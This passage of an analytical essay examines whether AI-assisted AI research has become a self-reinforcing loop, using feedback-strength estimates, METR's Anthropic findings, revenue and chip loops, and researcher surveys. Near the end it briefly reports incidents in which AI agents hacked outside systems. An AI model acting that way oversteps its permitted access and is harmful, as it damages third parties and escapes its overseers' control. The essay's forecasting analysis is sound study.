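Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions imply that a loop with a strength of 0.56 would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast, though they don't make this calculation themselves. A strength of 0.5 would double the pace, and 0.8 would produce OpenAI's fivefold acceleration. The formula breaks down only when the strength reaches 1, because there is no longer a steady pace.

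By METR's central figures, AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a strength of about 0.38. The loop could be stronger if the pace is still adjusting to the latest models. But an acceleration of this size doesn't by itself imply that the loop has become self-sustaining, since a strength of 0.67 would explain even progress that was three times as fast.

thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as reading the report to mean that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed. Even if she is right, the threshold requires a doubling, which a loop at half the critical strength could produce as long as outside inputs kept growing.

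Burtsev makes the same distinction, arguing that a loop can cross the critical point before anyone notices an acceleration, because gains at first amplify themselves very slowly. The delay between an improvement and the further gains it brings through a better model also limits how fast a lead can grow. If τ is this delay and R the reproduction number, the lead's growth rate can't exceed ln R / τ, however many researchers or chips the lab has. With a delay of eight months, the lead takes at least 30 months to double if R is 1.2, and at least eight if R is 2. To go faster, the lab has to shorten the delay, for example by using each new model internally before its release.

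### How much the inputs matter

The comparison between 9 and 15 percent depends on inputs that are all uncertain. Here is a check on how far the result changes with different ones, which goes beyond what the paper itself calculates:

| Assumption | Gain per point needed | Gain per point reported | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's values | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
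| Labour is only 0.4 of research input | 15% | 3.5% | 0.23 |
| Both of these changes | 7% | 3.5% | 0.47 |
| Staff overestimated their gain by a factor of 1.5 | 15% | 6% | 0.40 |

The tenfold figure, one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite, raises the return to research to ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1, which reverses the conclusion. So the answer to whether AI development is already self-reinforcing can depend on which published estimate of algorithmic progress one uses.

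But the tenfold estimate doesn't fit well with the other inputs. At 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase, tenfold efficiency growth adds 15 points a year. That is about the entire yearly rise in the Epoch index since 2024, which leaves no room for any contribution from the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Tenfold efficiency growth fits the observed trend only if each 2.7-fold increase adds about 3.9 points instead of 6.5. The gain needed per point is then 12 percent, again above 9. The paper's own values imply about 17 points a year, which is close to the trend.

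The return to research may also be lower than 1. The share of OpenAI's research compute used by coding agents rose a hundredfold, which suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year. If effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency still tripled, the return would be 0.68, and each point would have to add 23 percent to research effort.

The figure of 9 percent per point is probably too high. It counts a gain in staff output as a gain in all research effort, including experiments that need chips. If labour is 0.4 of the input, as in the earlier calculation of research uplift, a fourfold increase in labour over 16 points adds only 3.5 percent per point. The calculation also combines a reported gain for Mythos Preview with the score of Opus 4.8, although Mythos Preview appears to have been three or four points stronger. Using a gap of 19 or 20 points lowers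 the 9 percent to about 7 percent, before any correction for labour's share.

Cunningham and colleagues expect research effort to respond more strongly to model capability as models improve. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's latest self-reports don't clearly show a further rise in this response. Staff reported a fourfold gain in March 2026 and a twelvefold gain in October, but the models were also improving quickly. At 29 points a year, they gained about 17 points in those seven months, so the multiple grew by ln 3 / 17, or about 6.5 percent, per point. These figures come from informal polls and Anthropic's own capability scale, so they can't rule out a stronger response.

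The paper also suggests a way to estimate the response of research effort without relying on self-reported productivity. Older research on the trade-off between training and inference implies that one extra point on the index is equivalent to giving AI agents 15 to 30 percent more computing power. If a lab spends its money sensibly, the response of research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running agents. For the response to reach 15 percent, a lab would therefore have to spend at least half of its research budget on agents if the upper estimate is right, and all of it if the lower one is.

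No lab publishes that share of research spending, though it would be one of the most useful numbers to have. If it rises from 5 to 25 percent, the loop becomes five times as strong, even if a one-point gain in capability is equivalent to adding no more agents than before.

### If AI did all the research

Arguments for an explosion usually assume a future in which AI has replaced human researchers. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version. Better algorithms let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, those researchers find still better algorithms, and so on.

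In this version, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles research effort, so the response of effort and the response of capability multiply to 1. The condition then depends only on the return to research, which is how fast efficiency has grown relative to the research effort behind it. The loop explodes if the return is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. The paper's estimate is exactly 1.

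Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that the feedback from automating AI research could overcome diminishing returns, and that progress could then accelerate significantly through better software, without more chips. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas disagree. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that they estimated a similar model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, even while progress accelerated.

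The rising cost is inconclusive because people did most of that research and the cost of AI labour may fall as models improve. But the history of other fields supports Garicano and Imas. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more researchers.

The simplest version also leaves out experiments. If they make up 0.6 of research input and the lab gets no more chips for them, the return to research has to exceed 2.5 instead of 1. Even the estimate based on tenfold algorithmic progress puts the return at only 2.1. Working in parallel also makes the condition harder to meet, because, as Epoch points out, a thousand researchers working at once may achieve much less than one researcher working a thousand times as long.

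However, experiments may be less of an obstacle than past progress suggests. Most of the big algorithmic gains since 2012 seem to have needed ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found these methods because they expected more compute and had little reason to look for methods that do best in small runs. An AI research team with a fixed number of chips would have good reason to look for those, though nobody knows how many remain to be found.

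### Loops through revenue and chips

If a lab's models earn money, better models bring in more revenue, which the lab can spend on more chips to make the next models better. Progress could then sustain itself, even though software improvements on a fixed number of chips would gradually stop.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these economic loops together with the technological ones, in which research in one sector makes research in another more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are stronger than diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, where AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, output becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the model if automation spreads fast enough.

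Much of this result comes from its starting point, since AI hasn't fully automated software research. But economic loops could matter before that happens. Cunningham and colleagues give a version of the condition with these loops added, and leave it to future work to estimate their strength. A rough estimate is possible from figures they cite. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the best models gained about 15 points, so each point came with about 7 percent more revenue. Suppose that capability caused all of that growth and that spending on chips grows in line with revenue. The strengths add up as follows:

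- AI's direct help with research, with labour at 0.4 of the input: 0.23
- Revenue that pays for larger training runs: 0.073 × 6.5 = 0.48
- Revenue that pays for experiments and research agents: 0.6 × 0.073 × 6.5 = 0.29

The total is 0.99, just below the threshold. The two routes through revenue contribute more than three times as much as AI's direct help. If capability gains explain only half of the revenue growth, and new customers would have brought the other half anyway, the total drops to 0.61.

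The loops through revenue are much slower than the software loop, because a lab has to order chips and find somewhere to run them. Investors also fund much of labs' spending, so a lab's budget depends on investors' expectations as well as on revenue from its models. If investors lose confidence, the lab may have to buy fewer chips even as its models improve.

Chip supply could weaken the loops too. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute prices may be rising, which would happen if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. Rising prices would therefore be a sign of progress, but they would also mean that each extra dollar of revenue buys less compute. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by The Economist that it led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in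 the first three months of 2026.

The loop still looks weak across the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. A single AI company can grow very fast even while most firms see no such effects, so the loop through a lab's own revenue is likely to matter first.

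### Short spurts and narrow acceleration

A loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. In one of Burtsev's models, research gets harder as a lab approaches the limit of its current approach. The difficulty is 2 divided by the share of progress still available. If the gain from AI's help is 4, the reproduction number starts at 4/2 = 2. Once half the available progress has been made, the difficulty has risen to 4 and the reproduction number has fallen to 1, so the loop stops amplifying. A new approach could move the limit and start another spurt.

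The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect would instead end because the parts of training that AI helps least would hold back the rest.

An acceleration could also last but stay narrow, if models kept getting better at the easily checked tasks that speed up AI research, such as writing fast code, but not at running a business or judging a legal argument. Cunningham and colleagues account for this case by adding a term to their condition. The term measures how the link between algorithmic efficiency and broad capabilities changes as efficiency grows. Suppose the narrow loop has a total of 1.1, enough to sustain itself, but the link weakens by 0.2 percent for each 1 percent gain in efficiency. The total for broad capabilities is then 0.9, so AI gets better at AI research ever faster while its broad capabilities don't accelerate.

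*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research wouldn't be enough to produce a general superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Part of the reason automation wouldn't be enough may be that a lab can generate endless coding problems with automatic checks but has far fewer reliable examples of good judgement.

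According to Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to the kind of mathematics AI is best at, where great persistence turns up many easy discoveries. Models went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems in about three years, and he expects a similarly sudden change in AI research.

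Models can gain a skill suddenly, as they did in mathematics, but a proof is usually much easier to check than a research idea. A lab may need an expensive run and weeks of waiting to find out whether a new training method works at full scale. In METR's speedrun test, the agents soon ran out of easy improvements even though the scoring was automatic, which suggests that persistence has limits.

A narrow acceleration could still become broad. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that only tries to improve benchmark scores but discovers a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. That method could improve broad capabilities very quickly. METR's estimate that progress has doubled covers well-specified tasks, so it is consistent with either a narrow acceleration or the early part of a broad one.

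### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI but estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' values imply that it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger, but more cautious inputs remove most of the difference. The required factor rises to 4.4 if labour is 0.4 of research input, and to about six if staff also overestimated their gain by a factor of 1.5.

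Naam separates five types of self-improvement, from AI that makes researchers more productive to a runaway loop. He sees progress on the first two, since AI helps researchers and strong models can train smaller ones. He doesn't yet see clear evidence of the more autonomous types, and he thinks a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough.

Naam's most specific evidence is OpenAI's chart of how often its agents complete research tasks. They succeeded without human intervention on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which their success rate fell to 80 percent was roughly 15 minutes. Naam compares this with the horizon one would expect from benchmarks. By Epoch's rule of thumb, a five-point gain on its index corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon. That would give GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon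 of about four hours at 80 percent success and GPT-6 Astra one of about 11 hours, which are 16 and 44 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's chart.

He acknowledges that the tasks aren't the same. Measuring the horizon at 80 percent success also makes the agents look especially weak. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to the 15-minute horizon and the success rate reported for tasks of four to eight hours (35 percent, or under 18 percent without human help) gives a horizon at 50 percent success of between one and two and a quarter hours. Success falls only slowly as OpenAI's tasks get longer, so the agents fail at some very short tasks but also finish some that would take most of a day. They may fail at short tasks because the request was vague or depended on something only the researcher knew, and these problems have little to do with a task's length.

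The chart is good evidence that OpenAI's agents couldn't run the company's research by themselves. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, which depends on how much AI adds to research, whether or not it works alone. The July results are more informative because they were similar to the average for the whole period, even though OpenAI's models had improved. Researchers may have given the better models harder tasks, but if they didn't, benchmark gains were hardly carrying over to OpenAI's research.

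Naam also argued in September that progress showed no sign of speeding up. That fitted the public data at the time, but METR's findings at Anthropic now count against it. He could still be right that the loop is well below the threshold, because a loop at less than half the threshold strength is enough to explain what METR measured.

### How METR's findings changed expectations

The November report surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Before it came out, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and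 experienced forecasters gave 8 percent.

The report also strengthens the case that the acceleration won't end soon. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted so long. METR also found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year.

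thezvi concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This goes further than the public evidence allows. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't judge whether METR found that chips and ideas were plentiful or simply saw no shortage yet. Nor can anyone put the new pace straight into the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, because the estimate of the return to research assumes that algorithmic efficiency has been growing steadily. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the return after such a change as work still to do.

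Automating AI research would also not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor autonomously. Either would let AI do work that people do now, but progress could still slow if ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

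Some AI companies want to act despite the uncertainty. After several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown in frontier development. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

Researchers were divided even before the acceleration. Field and colleagues held their 25 interviews in August and September 2025, just before METR's breakpoint. Twenty of the 25 interviewees counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But in 16 interviews, people raised technical doubts about explosive growth, citing compute as a possible limit in 11 of them and data in five. Fifteen interviewees distinguished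 coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

Most researchers at frontier labs saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the labs had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong, and some academics said that raising such scenarios could damage their reputation. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a lab, and labs have an incentive to impress investors. The sample can't show which of these reasons for the difference matters most, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations.
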